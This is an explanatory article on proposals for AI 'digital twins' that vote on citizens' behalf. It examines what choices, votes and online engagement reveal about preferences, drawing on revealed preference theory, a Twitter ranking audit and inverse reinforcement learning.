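# Machine-learning models of citizens' values as a basis for deciding on their behalf

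## The proposal to decide for people from a model of their values

Machine-learning models can use records of a person's past choices and statements to predict some of their future choices. Film and music services rely on such predictions. Since 2018, several researchers and technologists have proposed using them in politics. A model trained on one citizen's data would predict how that citizen would vote on a policy question and, in stronger versions of the proposal, also cast the vote. Such a model is usually called a *digital twin*, which is conditioned on data about one person and meant to answer or act as that person would. A *delegated decision* is one that a system makes in a person's name without asking them about that case.

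*One Person, One Bot* (2025) quotes a description of this proposal as "an ensemble of AI agents, each controlled by its own human". It differs from the "AI politician", a single system that takes in everybody's views and then decides. The ensemble's appeal depends on whether each agent accurately represents its own human's views, and so on what data about a person can reveal.

### Three versions

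The best-known version is augmented democracy. *Augmented Democracy*, the question-and-answer page that accompanies César Hidalgo's TED talk, describes a system in which each user has a digital twin that predicts how they would vote on a bill before the national parliament. Users supply the data voluntarily and can withdraw it. They provide some of it actively, by answering questionnaires and correcting the twin when it gets a vote wrong. The rest is passive data, such as reading habits, purchases and social media activity. The twin combines this data with information about the bill. Each user picks the prediction algorithm from an open marketplace and can switch at any time. The data can be kept in a store that the user controls, so that no one company holds everybody's. Adding up the predictions gives an estimate of the support the bill would have had if the users had voted themselves.

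Hidalgo asked only for unofficial experiments, with no effect on law, in which each user's predicted votes would be visible to that user alone. He thought the software of the time was too crude to make competent twins. But he also described a "dial" for moving from present-day democracy to a system in which twins handle most decisions. At the starting point, every twin copies the vote of the representative elected in its user's district, which reproduces the present system exactly. Large language models have since overcome some of the software's limitations, and Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo (2024) tested such twins on the policy choices of Brazilian volunteers in *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy*.

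In February 2026, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, made a related suggestion for online organisations whose members vote on how to run them. Members who lack the time usually hand their voting power to a delegate, which leaves them with little say and concentrates power in a few hands. According to Traders Union's *Vitalik Buterin outlines AI vision for decentralized governance*, he proposed giving each member a private language model trained on that person's writing, conversations and directly stated preferences. The model would vote on routine matters and return important or ambiguous ones to the person, with the relevant context. The rule for when to ask is important because it protects people from errors that the model flags as doubtful, but not from wrong predictions that it makes with confidence.

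The third version comes with a product plan. NEAR is a blockchain whose token holders vote on its rules through a body called House of Stake. House of Stake's launch post describes a future phase with "governance copilots and autonomous delegates" trained on users' values and community norms, in which agents represent thousands of people at once. NEAR Foundation's *AI Governance Product Roadmap* set late 2025 as the date for a dashboard that scores proposals, and the first quarter of 2026 for a Delegate Agent that votes based on those scores. The initial scores cover clarity, completeness, use of the right template, and fit with NEAR's mission and priorities. Personalisation from users' private data and feedback from users' ratings of the agent's votes were planned only as later upgrades. So the first delegate would have voted on general criteria rather than on a model of any token holder's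 values. One reply on the forum called even that premature and urged a cap on the voting power that people could delegate to the agent.

It is safest to treat the NEAR delegate as a plan. NEAR Foundation's *Governance Public Roadmap* lists no AI delegate for the first quarter of 2026, and NEAR's *Shade Agents (deprecated)* announced that active maintenance of the software framework for the type of agent the delegate was to be would end after 19 April 2026. House of Stake does hold votes, however. In November 2026, as The Block's *NEAR governance approves proposal to cut token issuance ceiling to 1.6%* (2026) reported, it backed a cut in the ceiling on new tokens from 2.5% a year to 1.6%, phased in over 24 months. The proposal argued that the old rate moved value to holders who stake their tokens (commit them to securing the network) from holders of the roughly 57% of tokens not staked. Even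 on this technical-looking setting, a delegate's vote takes a side between groups with opposed interests. House of Stake also gives more voting power to people who lock up their tokens for longer. This makes it closer to a shareholders' meeting than to an electorate, so lessons from it may not carry over to citizens.

### The motive

All three versions respond to the same complaint, that there are more decisions than people can attend to. Hidalgo argues from two experiments in direct democracy. Decide Madrid let residents of a city of millions vote on public investment, including 30 million euros in the latest round he cites, but only a few proposals ever drew more than a few dozen votes. Chile's Senador Virtual had let the public vote on senate bills for over a decade, but each bill drew only a few thousand votes. Since the communication technology already existed, he concludes that the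 scarce resource is people's time and cognitive bandwidth. *Habermolt* (2026), a paper on a public platform where AI agents deliberate for people, similarly argues that AI mediators still need participants to be present, so human attention limits how many can take part, whereas an AI representative can take part when the person it represents cannot.

The turnout figures support this reading but don't establish it. People may also stay away because they don't care about the question, trust their neighbours to settle it, or expect the city to ignore the result. A twin removes a constraint for people who had no time to vote, but it also votes on behalf of people who preferred not to take part, and the turnout figures don't distinguish between the two groups.

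Another motive is that parties and candidates offer proposals in bundles, as Gudiño-Rosero (2026) observes in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*. Bundling saves voters the work of judging each proposal, but the bundles on offer may not suit everyone. Someone who likes one party's transport policy and another's tax policy has to give up one of them. An agent that could judge each proposal separately would save voters the same work without forcing that choice.

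### Four things to do with the same model

Suppose a model gives an 80% chance that a citizen would vote yes on some proposal. What follows depends on the use.

A model of a citizen's values can be used to advise that citizen. The citizen sees the prediction, perhaps with reasons, and votes as they like, though bad advice can still do harm. Ordinary chatbots already do a rough version of this. *Chatbot Voting Advice Could Help and Harm Voters. Let's Regulate Accordingly* (Erikson, 2026) reports that before the British local elections of May 2026, one in seven voters were open to using a chatbot to decide how to vote, and nearly 5% had done so. Before the Dutch parliamentary election of October 2025, one in ten citizens planned to do so. The Dutch data protection authority warned against it after finding that popular chatbots vastly over-recommended two of the fifteen parties.

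The model can cast a default vote, which stands unless the citizen changes it. This formally keeps the citizen in charge, but checking the votes takes attention, and the reason for having the system was that citizens have too little of it. If people lack the time to vote on two hundred bills, they probably lack the time to check two hundred predicted votes, and many of the defaults will be final.

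The model can cast a binding vote that the person has no chance to change. Buterin's routine votes come close to this, and so would a NEAR delegate's votes between its users' reviews.

Models of individual citizens can also be used to estimate what a whole population wants, without casting a vote for anyone. Individual mistakes matter less here, provided they don't all lean one way. Suppose 600 of 1,000 residents support a proposal and 400 oppose it. If the models misclassify a quarter of each group, they predict 450 + 100 = 550 in favour, which is the correct majority despite 250 errors. If they misclassify a quarter of the supporters and none of the opponents, they make only 150 errors but predict 450 in favour, and the proposal wrongly appears to fail. Accuracy per person is therefore a poor guide to accuracy about the population, and a good estimate of the total can hide a great many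 predicted votes that the people concerned would reject.

### A resident and a bus lane

The proposals use the terms "preferences", "values" and "interests" loosely, but one example is enough to show how they differ. A city wants to replace the parking on Ana's street with a bus lane.

A *choice* is something Ana does on a particular occasion, from the options open to her, such as driving to work this morning. A *preference* is her ranking of one option over another, all things considered, such as the lane over the parking. A *value* is something she thinks gives her reasons for choosing, and she can use it to judge her own preferences. Ana thinks a street should serve neighbours who cannot drive, so she may find her own wish to keep the parking a little selfish. Her *interest* is what would make her life go better, whether or not she wants it or knows about it. The lane might be in her interest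 because her employer is about to move to the other end of the bus route.

A *revealed preference* is one that an observer attributes to someone based on what they chose from the available options. Ana drives every day, so the observer infers that she prefers driving to taking the bus, which is currently slow. A *stated preference* is one that a person reports in a survey, an interview or written instructions. For example, Ana says in the city's survey that she supports the lane. *Preference inference* means estimating what someone prefers from any of this evidence.

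Ana can drive daily, support the lane and feel uneasy about her parking space without being inconsistent. But a system that votes for her has to output one answer, which can depend on which of these it is meant to reflect. *From Delegates to Trustees* (2025) gives a language model a written profile of a voter and prompts it to predict that voter's yes or no on a policy. In one condition the model acts as a delegate, who follows what people want, and in the other as a trustee, who looks to their long-term interests. For some voters and policies, the same profile leads to different predicted votes in the two conditions.

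### From past choices to a prediction

A *choice model* is a formula that gives the probability of choosing one option over another from weights on their features. The simplest one in common use works with log-odds, the natural logarithm of the probability of choosing A divided by the probability of choosing B:

log-odds of A over B = w₁(a₁ − b₁) + w₂(a₂ − b₂) + …

Here a₁ and b₁ are the amounts of the first feature that A and B have, w₁ is the weight this person puts on that feature, and so on for the other features.

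Let A be the bus lane and B the street as it is. The first feature is minutes saved per bus trip, with a weight for Ana of 0.3 per minute. The second is parking spaces lost, with a weight of −0.05 per space. The lane saves 6 minutes and removes 20 spaces, so the log-odds are 0.3 × 6 − 0.05 × 20 = 1.8 − 1.0 = 0.8. Log-odds L correspond to a probability of 1/(1 + e^−L), which is about 0.69 here. If the plan removed 40 spaces instead, the log-odds would be 1.8 − 2.0 = −0.2 and the probability 0.45, so the model would favor B. The ratio of the weights means that, for Ana, one minute saved makes up for six lost spaces.

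To estimate the weights, an analyst shows Ana pairs of street plans, or collects pairs from her past votes, and a computer searches for the weights that make her choices most probable. Their overall size matters as well as their ratio. Doubling both keeps the exchange rate at six spaces a minute but raises the log-odds for the first plan to 1.6 and the probability that she chooses it to 0.83. Larger weights therefore describe someone whose choices depart less often from the trade-off.

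A language model used as a twin also estimates the probability of a person's next answer from a record of their previous answers, but it has no such short list of weights to inspect.

To vote, a system has to turn a probability of 0.69 into a yes. Even if the probability is exactly right, that vote will be wrong in 31% of such cases. Under a rule like Buterin's, a designer might have the agent refer any question below 90% back to the person. Ana would then decide this one herself, because 0.69 is below that threshold, which corresponds to log-odds of about 2.2. A lower threshold would save her time but allow more wrong votes. Changing the threshold does not correct for a feature that the model leaves out. On reflection, Ana cares about neighbours who cannot drive, but the formula above has no term for them, so the result of 0.69 does not take them into account.

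### The argument in five premises

Put together, the case for letting a model decide runs roughly as follows.

1. What people do and say is evidence of what they prefer.
2. That evidence is enough to fix what they prefer.
3. There is something stable there to find, and it is what the person values.
4. A model can predict this person's verdict on new questions.
5. A correct prediction entitles a system to decide.

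Hardly anyone denies the first premise outright, though people can disagree about how much a given choice shows. The second is much stronger, since evidence can bear on a question and still be consistent with several answers. The third contains two claims, that Ana's preference is stable and that she would endorse it. Her preference might change from month to month (Hidalgo himself asks whether the preferences people report to such a system should have an expiry date), or it might stay the same for years even though she would disown it. The fourth is an empirical claim that experiments can test directly. The fifth is a claim about authority, and it could be false even if a model predicted Ana perfectly.

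A defender of the proposal need not claim that any of the premises holds perfectly. Without the twin, Ana relies on a councillor elected on a bundle of promises, or abstains because she is busy. For premises two to four, it may be enough that the twin does better than those alternatives. This defence is strongest for population estimates and advice, which depend little or not at all on the fifth premise. A binding vote needs all five, and doing better than the councillor is a weaker defence there than it sounds, because Ana and her neighbours can vote the councillor out. The following sections test the premises in this order.

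## What a choice shows about a preference

The case for delegation begins with the premise that what people do is evidence of what they prefer. Economists have a precise theory of that evidence, which Paul Samuelson introduced in 1938. He wanted to explain consumers' behaviour without appealing to utility, which earlier economists had understood as an inner quantity of satisfaction. Nobody could measure that quantity, but anyone can observe prices and purchases. If a shopper buys one basket of goods when she could have afforded another, she reveals a preference for the basket she bought, and the economist needn't know how either would have made her feel.

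### A test for consistency

A pair of numbers can represent a bundle of goods, so (1, 2) means one loaf of bread and two litres of milk. *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* (2025) sets out the standard definition: a shopper directly reveals a preference for bundle x over bundle y if she bought x when y cost the same or less. If y cost less, the revealed preference is strict.

Samuelson's consistency condition, which economists now call the weak axiom, requires that a shopper who has revealed a preference for bundle x over bundle y never reveal one for y over x. With three or more goods, she can meet this condition for every pair of bundles and still choose x over y, y over z and z over x. The Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP) applies to cycles of any length. If a chain of choices leads from x down to y, she must never buy y when x is strictly cheaper.

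A shopper's choices can contradict each other. In the first week bread costs 1 and milk costs 2, and she buys one bread and two milks, or (1, 2), for 5. The bundle (2, 1) would have cost 4. In the second week the prices are swapped, and she buys (2, 1) for 5 when (1, 2) would have cost 4. If she would always like a little more bread or milk, her first choice means that she ranks (1, 2) above (2, 1), because she could have bought (2, 1) plus something extra for the same money. By the same reasoning, her second choice means that she ranks (2, 1) above (1, 2), so no single ranking fits both choices.

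Real people fail such tests often enough that economists measure how badly. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) describes a method in which the analyst multiplies every budget by a factor e, between 0 and 1, before checking what else the shopper could have afforded. This shopper spent 5 and the alternative cost 4, so the contradiction disappears once e drops below 0.8. Loosely, she behaves like someone who wastes up to a fifth of her money. An analyst can't tell from this figure whether she miscounted, changed her mind, or had a guest in the second week who doesn't drink milk.

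### What Afriat's theorem proves

In 1967 Sydney Afriat proved that a finite set of purchases satisfies GARP if and only if there is a utility function, a formula that gives every bundle a score, under which each purchase was the best the shopper could afford. *Revealed Price Preference* (2018) points out that if any reasonable function fits the purchases, then so does one that is continuous, always rises with more goods, and rises by less with each extra unit.

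The utility function can be built from the purchases. Each purchase gets a score and a rate. According to *A Rationalization of the Weak Axiom of Revealed Preference* (2019), Hal Varian interpreted these in 1982 as the shopper's utility at that moment and the extra utility that one more unit of money would have brought. Each purchase sets a ceiling on the score of any other bundle. This ceiling is the purchase's own score plus its rate times the difference between what the other bundle would have cost that week and what the shopper spent. The utility of a bundle is the lowest of its ceilings. Suitable scores and rates always exist when the purchases satisfy GARP.

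Usually there are many, and they can disagree about exactly the question a delegate would have to answer. Take a second shopper, who buys (2, 1) at prices (1, 2) and (1, 2) at prices (2, 1). She spends 4 each week, and the other bundle would have cost 5, so she has contradicted nothing. Write b for loaves and m for litres, and compare two functions:

- U = the smaller of b + 2m and 2b + m + ½
- V = the smaller of b + 2m + ½ and 2b + m

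Both U and V fit her purchases perfectly. In the first week her budget keeps b + 2m at 4 or below, so no bundle she can afford scores more than 4 on U, and (2, 1) scores exactly 4. In the second week the highest U score among the bundles she can afford is 4.5, which is the score of (1, 2). The same check works for V with the weeks swapped. But U ranks (1, 2) above (2, 1), by 4.5 to 4, and V ranks them in the opposite order by the same margin. If she could have either bundle, a system that had learned U would choose a different one for her than a system that had learned V, and her purchases give no reason to prefer either system.

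For groceries, observing more purchases at other prices would narrow the gap, and with enough of them it may become too small to matter. Citizens make far fewer political choices, and nobody regularly varies the price of a policy, such as a bus lane, to see how they respond.

Another limit would remain even with more data. Suppose the second shopper has never compared two bundles and spends half her money on bread and half on milk out of habit. With 4 to spend, she buys (2, 1) in the first week and (1, 2) in the second. Her purchases will pass GARP at any prices, because someone who wanted to maximise b × m would buy the same things. A man who shops from his sick neighbour's list can pass too, but the function then describes the neighbour's tastes. Afriat's theorem establishes that a function exists, not that it describes what the shopper is aiming at or what is good for her. Three well-known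 objections concern the inference from the function to her aims or her good.

### Belief, duty and the menu

People's choices depend on what they believe. Suppose Ana votes against a bus lane on her street because she has heard that it would slow down ambulances. If the rumour is false, she has voted against the option she would have preferred had she known the truth, and a model that learns from her vote that she opposes bus lanes will repeat her mistake on the next street. The philosopher Daniel Hausman concluded in *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory* (2000) that the notion of revealed preference is unclear and that economists should abandon it. He accepts the concern behind it, that economic claims should be testable, but thinks economists were wrong to infer that they must not mention beliefs and other unobservable states.

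An example in *Revealed mistakes and revealed preferences* shows that what we can infer about a person's preferences from her choices can depend on what she believes. A person watches a coin land heads six times, then bets on the next flip so that she gets blueberries if it lands tails and huckleberries if it lands heads. After six tails, she swaps the berries. If she commits the gambler's fallacy and thinks a change is due, she has attached blueberries to the result she expects, so she likes blueberries more. If she believes in streaks, the same bets show that she likes huckleberries more. If she just enjoys betting on changes, they show nothing about which berry she prefers. More generally, Zambrano shows in *Testable implications of subjective expected utility theory* that if an analyst sees only a person's actions, and knows neither her payoffs nor her beliefs, any sequence of actions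 is one that some utility maximiser would take.

Amartya Sen raised a different problem in *Rational Fools* (1977) by distinguishing sympathy from commitment. Someone who helps a neighbour out of sympathy feels better when the neighbour does, so helping also serves her own welfare. Someone who helps out of commitment does so because she thinks she should, even if she expects to be worse off. Sen writes that choice can be "a compromise among a variety of considerations" (quoted in *Amartya Sen's commitments*, 2012), of which the chooser's own welfare may be only one.

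How serious this problem is depends on what "preference" means. If it means what would please the person, a juror who gives up a week's wages to serve has chosen against her preference. If it means her ranking with everything considered, that ranking already includes her duty, and she has chosen what she prefers. The second meaning preserves the link between choice and preference, but a choice then shows less about the reasons behind it, which a delegate needs to know as soon as circumstances change. If Ana votes for the lane only because she promised a neighbour who cannot drive, her next vote after the neighbour moves away may differ from that of someone who simply likes buses, even though their records are identical. Sen thought that a single ranking could not represent such facts. He proposed adding "metarankings", which rank the preference orderings a person might have, including ones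 they wish they had.

Sen later objected that what people choose can depend on the other options available. In his best-known example, a guest is offered a fruit basket with only one apple left and politely takes nothing. If the basket had held two apples, she would have taken one. Adding a second apple reverses her choice between an apple and nothing, which breaks the consistency condition, yet she does not seem confused. Similarly, a voter may back a modest rent rule when the alternative is no rule, but reject it as a token measure when a stronger one is also on the ballot.

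### Preference as a summary of choices

Some economists reply that the theory was never meant to do what these objections require of it. Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer defended what they called "mindless economics" in 2008. In their view, an economic model is about choices, and the claim that someone prefers A to B is a claim about how she chooses, so evidence about what goes on in her head can neither support nor refute it.

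The philosopher Johanna Thoma offers a milder version in *In defence of revealed preference theory* (2020). She concedes that the theorist has to know enough about the chooser's mind to describe the options as the chooser sees them, which she calls a limited mentalism. On this account, Ana chose between a street where ambulances get through and a street where they don't. The polite guest declined "the last apple", which is a different option from "one of two apples", so her choices are consistent. With the options described properly, a preference can still be a pattern in behaviour. But a theorist who may redescribe options freely can make any behaviour consistent, and setting a sensible limit on redescription requires some knowledge of what the person finds relevant.

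This seems defensible in economics. A finance ministry can use a summary of how drivers choose to estimate how a fuel tax will affect sales. The same reading also offers a decent argument for digital twins. Election officials count every vote the same way, even one cast in error or out of duty, without asking for reasons. According to this argument, a twin that reproduces Ana's vote therefore supplies everything an election requires.

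The proposals for augmented democracy would predict votes from purchases, reading habits and social media activity. If Ana's preferences are nothing more than patterns in her choices, her record of driving to work shows only a pattern in driving, and it contains no votes on bus lanes. To infer her vote from that record, a designer has to suppose that something in Ana explains both, such as a dislike of buses or a tight morning schedule. Mindless economics was meant to do without this kind of supposition. The designer could rely on statistics instead, if people who drive as much as Ana mostly vote against bus lanes. That may well predict her vote, but then other people's choices mainly decide how the twin votes in her name.

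The summary reading also takes away a common reason for acting on a preference, as in "Give Ana the lane, because she prefers it". On this reading, "she prefers it" only means "she would choose it", so someone still has to explain why a choice she hasn't made should count as hers.

### Votes as evidence

A past vote is usually for a party or a candidate, and so for a whole bundle of policies. This limits its usefulness as evidence for a system that is supposed to vote on a citizen's behalf.

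Suppose a voter called Ben is choosing between two parties, P and Q, that disagree about transport, tax and housing. Ben agrees with P on transport and with Q on the other two. He gives transport a weight of 5 and tax and housing 2 each, so P scores 5, Q scores 4, and he votes for P. A system that treats his vote as support for P's whole programme would vote with him on transport and against him on tax and housing. It would get one bill in three right, which is worse than tossing a coin. Hidalgo's suggested starting point, where each twin copies the vote of the local representative, has this flaw whenever the representative follows the party line.

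Ben could side with either party on each of three issues, which makes eight possible sets of opinions. If he votes on these issues alone and nobody knows how much he cares about each, a vote for P rules out only the set in which he disagrees with P on all three. With any of the other seven, he would still vote for P if he cared enough about an issue on which he agrees with P.

Errors of this kind also may not cancel out across a population. Suppose three voters each care intensely about a different issue and agree with P on that issue only. P wins all three votes, yet two of the three voters oppose its position on every issue. Gudiño-Rosero gives the bundling of policies as one reason for wanting augmented democracy, but it is also a reason to distrust the voting records that such a system might learn from. Referendum votes and direct questions about single policies are much better evidence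 in this respect, and a careful designer would rely on them.

Tactical voting illustrates Hausman's point about belief, which he thought was most vivid when the best move depends on what others will do. A voter who likes a small party best may vote for a larger one because she thinks the small party cannot win. She casts the same vote as someone whose favourite is the larger party. The difference appears when the polls shift, or when a digital twin has to vote on a bill where no seat is at stake and so there is no reason to vote tactically.

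Ballots are secret, but much of the other political evidence about people comes from acts that others can see. Timur Kuran's *Private and Public Preferences* (1990) discusses an extreme case. A person who joins a riot against the government reveals that he would rather riot than not, but he doesn't necessarily want a new government, since he may only think it dangerous to stay out of the riot. Petitions, donations and posts are less extreme, but people sign and post in front of neighbours and employers, so a system that learns from these acts will pick up some of the social pressure along with the opinion.

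Abstention is the hardest record to interpret, and for most citizens on most questions it is the only record. A designer can treat it as missing data and fill the gap using the person's past votes, which assumes that she would have voted for similar reasons on the days she stayed at home. Or the designer can treat it as a choice, but then an accurate model of a habitual abstainer would abstain, and the system would reproduce the low turnout it was supposed to fix. A model that votes for her departs from her behaviour and relies on a theory of what she would want if she had the time.

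### When users want less of what they click on

Online behaviour is far more plentiful than voting, and social media platforms have built their feeds on it for years. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) ask whether this approach would work even for a platform whose only goal was its users' well-being. Their opening example is a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of crisps. The host might conclude that the guest loves crisps and refill the bowl, while the guest is hoping someone will take it away.

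In the model, each user has two selves. The impulsive self reacts to the item on the screen. With probability p, the item hooks the impulsive self, and the user goes on to the next item without considering whether to leave. The reflective self decides whether to open the app and, when the impulsive self isn't hooked, whether to stay. It gets an average value v from each item while it is still interested, and after each item it remains interested with probability q. Each item takes time, which the user could have spent on something worth W.

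A session therefore has two phases. The reflective self stays interested for 1/(1 − q) items on average and gains v − W from each. After that the user remains only for as long as the impulsive self is hooked, which takes another p/(1 − p) items on average, and each of these costs W and brings nothing. Adding the phases gives

expected items = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

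If the net benefit would be negative, the reflective self never opens the app and both quantities are zero.

Set v = 3, W = 1 and q = 0.5, and let the platform try out content that is more and more "moreish", the name that Kleinberg and colleagues give to p:

| Moreishness p | Items per session | Net benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 0 |
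| above 0.8 | 0 | 0 |

The platform observes the middle column, where every change looks like an improvement until the user deletes the app. If the platform had instead made its content interesting for longer, raising q to 0.8 with p at zero, sessions would again average 5 items, but the net benefit would be 10 instead of 1. The platform cannot use average session length to distinguish the two cases.

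Engagement can diverge from value even without weakness of will. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when the most engaging content differs from the best content, it must be either harder to stop consuming or longer-lasting but less valuable per item. Their example of the second kind is a drawn-out series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough. With p = 0, q = 0.8 and v = 1.5, the user watches 5 items for a net benefit of 2.5, when 2 good items would have given her 4.

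The model gives defenders of inference some encouragement. If none of the content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable, maximising engagement comes close to maximising benefit. A platform can look for a problem by surveying users after sessions. In the model, satisfaction eventually falls with session length if p is greater than q, and eventually rises if q is greater than p. The platform can also check whether users come back, because the reflective self makes that decision. Long sessions among a shrinking number of users are a bad sign. This suggests that a twin that learns from passive data should give more weight to deliberate acts, such as subscribing to a newspaper, than to lingering over a headline. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) similarly claims that clicks and views mostly reflect fast, emotional reactions.

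Kleinberg and colleagues' argument depends heavily on treating the reflective self's preferences as the user's actual preferences. They adopt this as a perspective and don't argue that it is always right. Someone who spends an evening watching silly videos and regrets it the next morning might be mistaken to regret it.

Users can also notice that their clicks train the feed and start clicking to shape it. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) models such a user as having a reflective side that decides whether to engage and an impulsive side that determines for how long. Whether she can steer the algorithm towards her interests depends on how far ahead she looks. If she skips a video to keep similar ones out of her feed, the skip is rather good evidence of the feed she wants, but not of whether she would have enjoyed that video.

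### An audit of Twitter's ranking

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) measures how far engagement differs from what users say they want on a real platform. The researchers recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. Each could take part up to four times, and together they completed 1,730 surveys. A browser extension recorded the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each user, and the researchers also gathered the ten most recent tweets from the accounts the user followed. Participants then saw both sets in random order and answered questions about each tweet, including whether they wanted to be shown tweets like it.

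Answers were scored −1 for "no", 0 for "indifferent" and 1 for "yes". Tweets from the engagement ranking averaged 0.526, slightly higher than the 0.507 for tweets from the chronological feed, a difference of about 0.06 standard deviations. But political tweets from the engagement ranking averaged 0.465, lower than the 0.519 for those from the chronological feed, a difference of 0.18 standard deviations. The political tweets selected by the engagement ranking were also angrier, by 0.75 standard deviations. Across the whole feed, it selected tweets that were more hostile towards the other political side, and they left readers feeling worse about that side. In Twitter's own randomised experiments, the engagement ranking had made people spend more time on the platform.

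These gaps are real but modest. Both feeds score about halfway between "indifferent" and "yes", and a defender of engagement data could fairly cite the overall result. The audit also compares two rankings without recording which tweets each participant went on to click, so it doesn't show how often people's clicks contradict their own answers. The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users generally. Still, the mismatch appears in political content, the part of the record most relevant to a political twin.

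Milli and colleagues (PNAS Nexus, 2025) then re-ranked each person's roughly twenty tweets by what that person said they wanted. The new top ten were less angry and less partisan than the engagement feed, almost entirely because they contained fewer tweets from the other political side and less hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. So part of people's preference for hearing from their own side seems to be deliberate, and a model based only on what people want on reflection would keep it. Since about half of the tweets in the pool came from the engagement ranking, a wider selection might have given a different result.

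Later work has mostly tried to bring what users say into the ranking. Ziv Epstein, Michael Bernstein and colleagues argued in PNAS against treating engagement as a stand-in for values (reported by Stanford University, 2026). In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young American adults arranged news feeds for imagined people with given values. The study found that ranking by stated preferences is a promising complement to ranking by engagement. Participants thought that platforms keep using engagement metrics because these suit their business, regardless of what users value.

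In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), participants described the feed they wanted, and an interview then drew out further preferences. Participants overwhelmingly approved these preferences but did not prefer the feeds built from the interviews, probably because the interviews didn't establish which preferences mattered more. The researchers have since added a step where users rank their priorities. In the bus lane example, the interviewer would have learned that Ana cares about travel time and parking, but not that one minute is worth six spaces to her. Choices are good at revealing trade-offs of this kind.

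*Compass* (2026), a tool for video feeds, uses both a user's behaviour and her own judgement. It tracks what she does and suggests preferences she might want to adopt, such as seeing more science facts. She can accept or edit these on a central page, which takes a little of her attention each time. The preferences then keep the feed steady when her clicks would otherwise change it.

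## Why behaviour alone cannot fix what a person wants

The second premise in the case for delegation is that people's behaviour is enough to establish what they prefer. A preference is *identifiable* if ideal, unlimited data would determine it uniquely under the stated assumptions. The shopper whose purchases fitted two utility functions with opposite rankings had made only two purchases, so more purchases might have shown which function was hers. More data would largely settle the question for someone who never makes mistakes, but if a person does make mistakes, no amount of data on their behaviour can establish their preferences by itself.

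Much of the work on this question comes from *inverse reinforcement learning*, a group of machine-learning methods that infer an agent's goals from its observed behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a *reward function*, which scores outcomes numerically, and a computer searches for behaviour that earns a high total. The inverse problem starts from the behaviour and looks for the reward function. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, who introduced the problem in 2000, noted that many different reward functions usually fit the same behaviour.

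### If people made no mistakes

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, separate two main sources of this ambiguity. One is harmless. Adding 10 to every score, or doubling them all, makes no difference to which behaviour is best, so scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4 describe the same goals as 0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1. (Someone with no goals at all could do anything, so any record is consistent with complete indifference. Amin and Singh set that case aside.)

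Behaviour can also leave a person's wants unclear because the person hasn't been observed in enough different situations. In one example, an agent in a maze always takes a shortest path to square x. It may want only x, or it may also value square y and pass through it whenever doing so adds no steps. An observer can find out by moving the walls. In one rebuilt maze, the agent heads for y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4. This shows that the agent values y, and gives an idea of how much more it values x.

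If the observer can build any environment, the second kind of ambiguity disappears. Amin and Singh's method pairs up the possible outcomes and lets the agent choose within each pair. Each round halves the number of candidates for the best outcome, and a similar contest finds the worst. The observer then offers the agent a choice between each remaining outcome for certain and a gamble between the best and the worst. If the agent chooses an outcome over a gamble with a 60% chance of the best, but not over one with a 70% chance, that outcome scores between 0.6 and 0.7 on a scale from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. Each further gamble halves that range. One environment can contain a gamble for every outcome, so the method needs few of them. With 16 outcomes, it needs 15 environments: four to find the best, four to find the worst and seven to bring every score to within 0.01.

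Amin and Singh think it unrealistic that an observer could control an agent's surroundings so completely. To use the method on Ana, a city would have to offer her lotteries between her favourite street plan and the one she most hates, and she would have to believe that it would build whichever came up. Amin and Singh also study an observer who can only add or remove walls in a maze of 100 squares. With a single maze, their best estimate of the rewards was off by more than 5 for some square, when the largest reward was 10. The observer can make good use of a limited number of experiments by choosing each new maze to rule out as many reward functions as possible, but cannot learn more than the available mazes can reveal.

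Inferring people's values from experiments on their choices requires them to choose optimally every time, which citizens do not do. If Ana misjudges probabilities, her choices between gambles no longer measure how she values the outcomes. This problem remains even though the varied situations citizens face over the years might serve as some of the experiments.

### The planner and the reward function

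Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop the requirement that the agent chooses well. They treat behaviour as the product of two things, neither of which an observer can see. One is the reward function R. The other is the *planner* p, the process, rational or not, that turns a reward function into behaviour. The planner includes all of a person's skill, haste, bias and forgetfulness. The result is a policy π, a complete list of what the person would do in every situation, so that

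p(R) = π

They assume that the observer already knows all of π and understands the environment perfectly. Such an observer can predict everything the person will do and would learn nothing more by watching her for longer. The remaining task is to split π into its two parts.

A planner is a process that turns a reward function into a policy, or way of behaving. For any policy π and any reward function, some planner produces π from that reward function. This is proved by the planner that produces π whatever reward function it receives. Behaviour therefore rules out no reward function unless the observer assumes something about the planner.

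Take a citizen called Clara, who always votes for the incumbent and would do so in any election she could face. Three very different explanations fit her record:

| Explanation | Reward function | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| She approves of incumbents and chooses well | 1 for voting for the incumbent, 0 for anything else | Picks the act with the highest score |
| She disapproves of them and chooses perversely | −1 for voting for the incumbent, 0 for anything else | Picks the act with the lowest score |
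| She votes by habit | 0 for everything | Picks the incumbent, whatever the scores |

These correspond to the three pairs that Armstrong and Mindermann call degenerate. The first is as strange as the others when applied to people in general, although it looks sensible for Clara. It gives a person 1 point for whatever she does, so she can never make a mistake. If Clara once ticked the wrong box because the ballot was confusing, this explanation implies that she wanted to tick it.

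A delegate's *regret*, the difference between the best total reward available and the total it earns, measures how badly it serves Clara. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues, which implies that whatever the delegate does, its regret under some reward function is at least half the largest regret that any conduct could cause. Since every reward function fits Clara's behaviour, her record cannot rule out that this one is hers.

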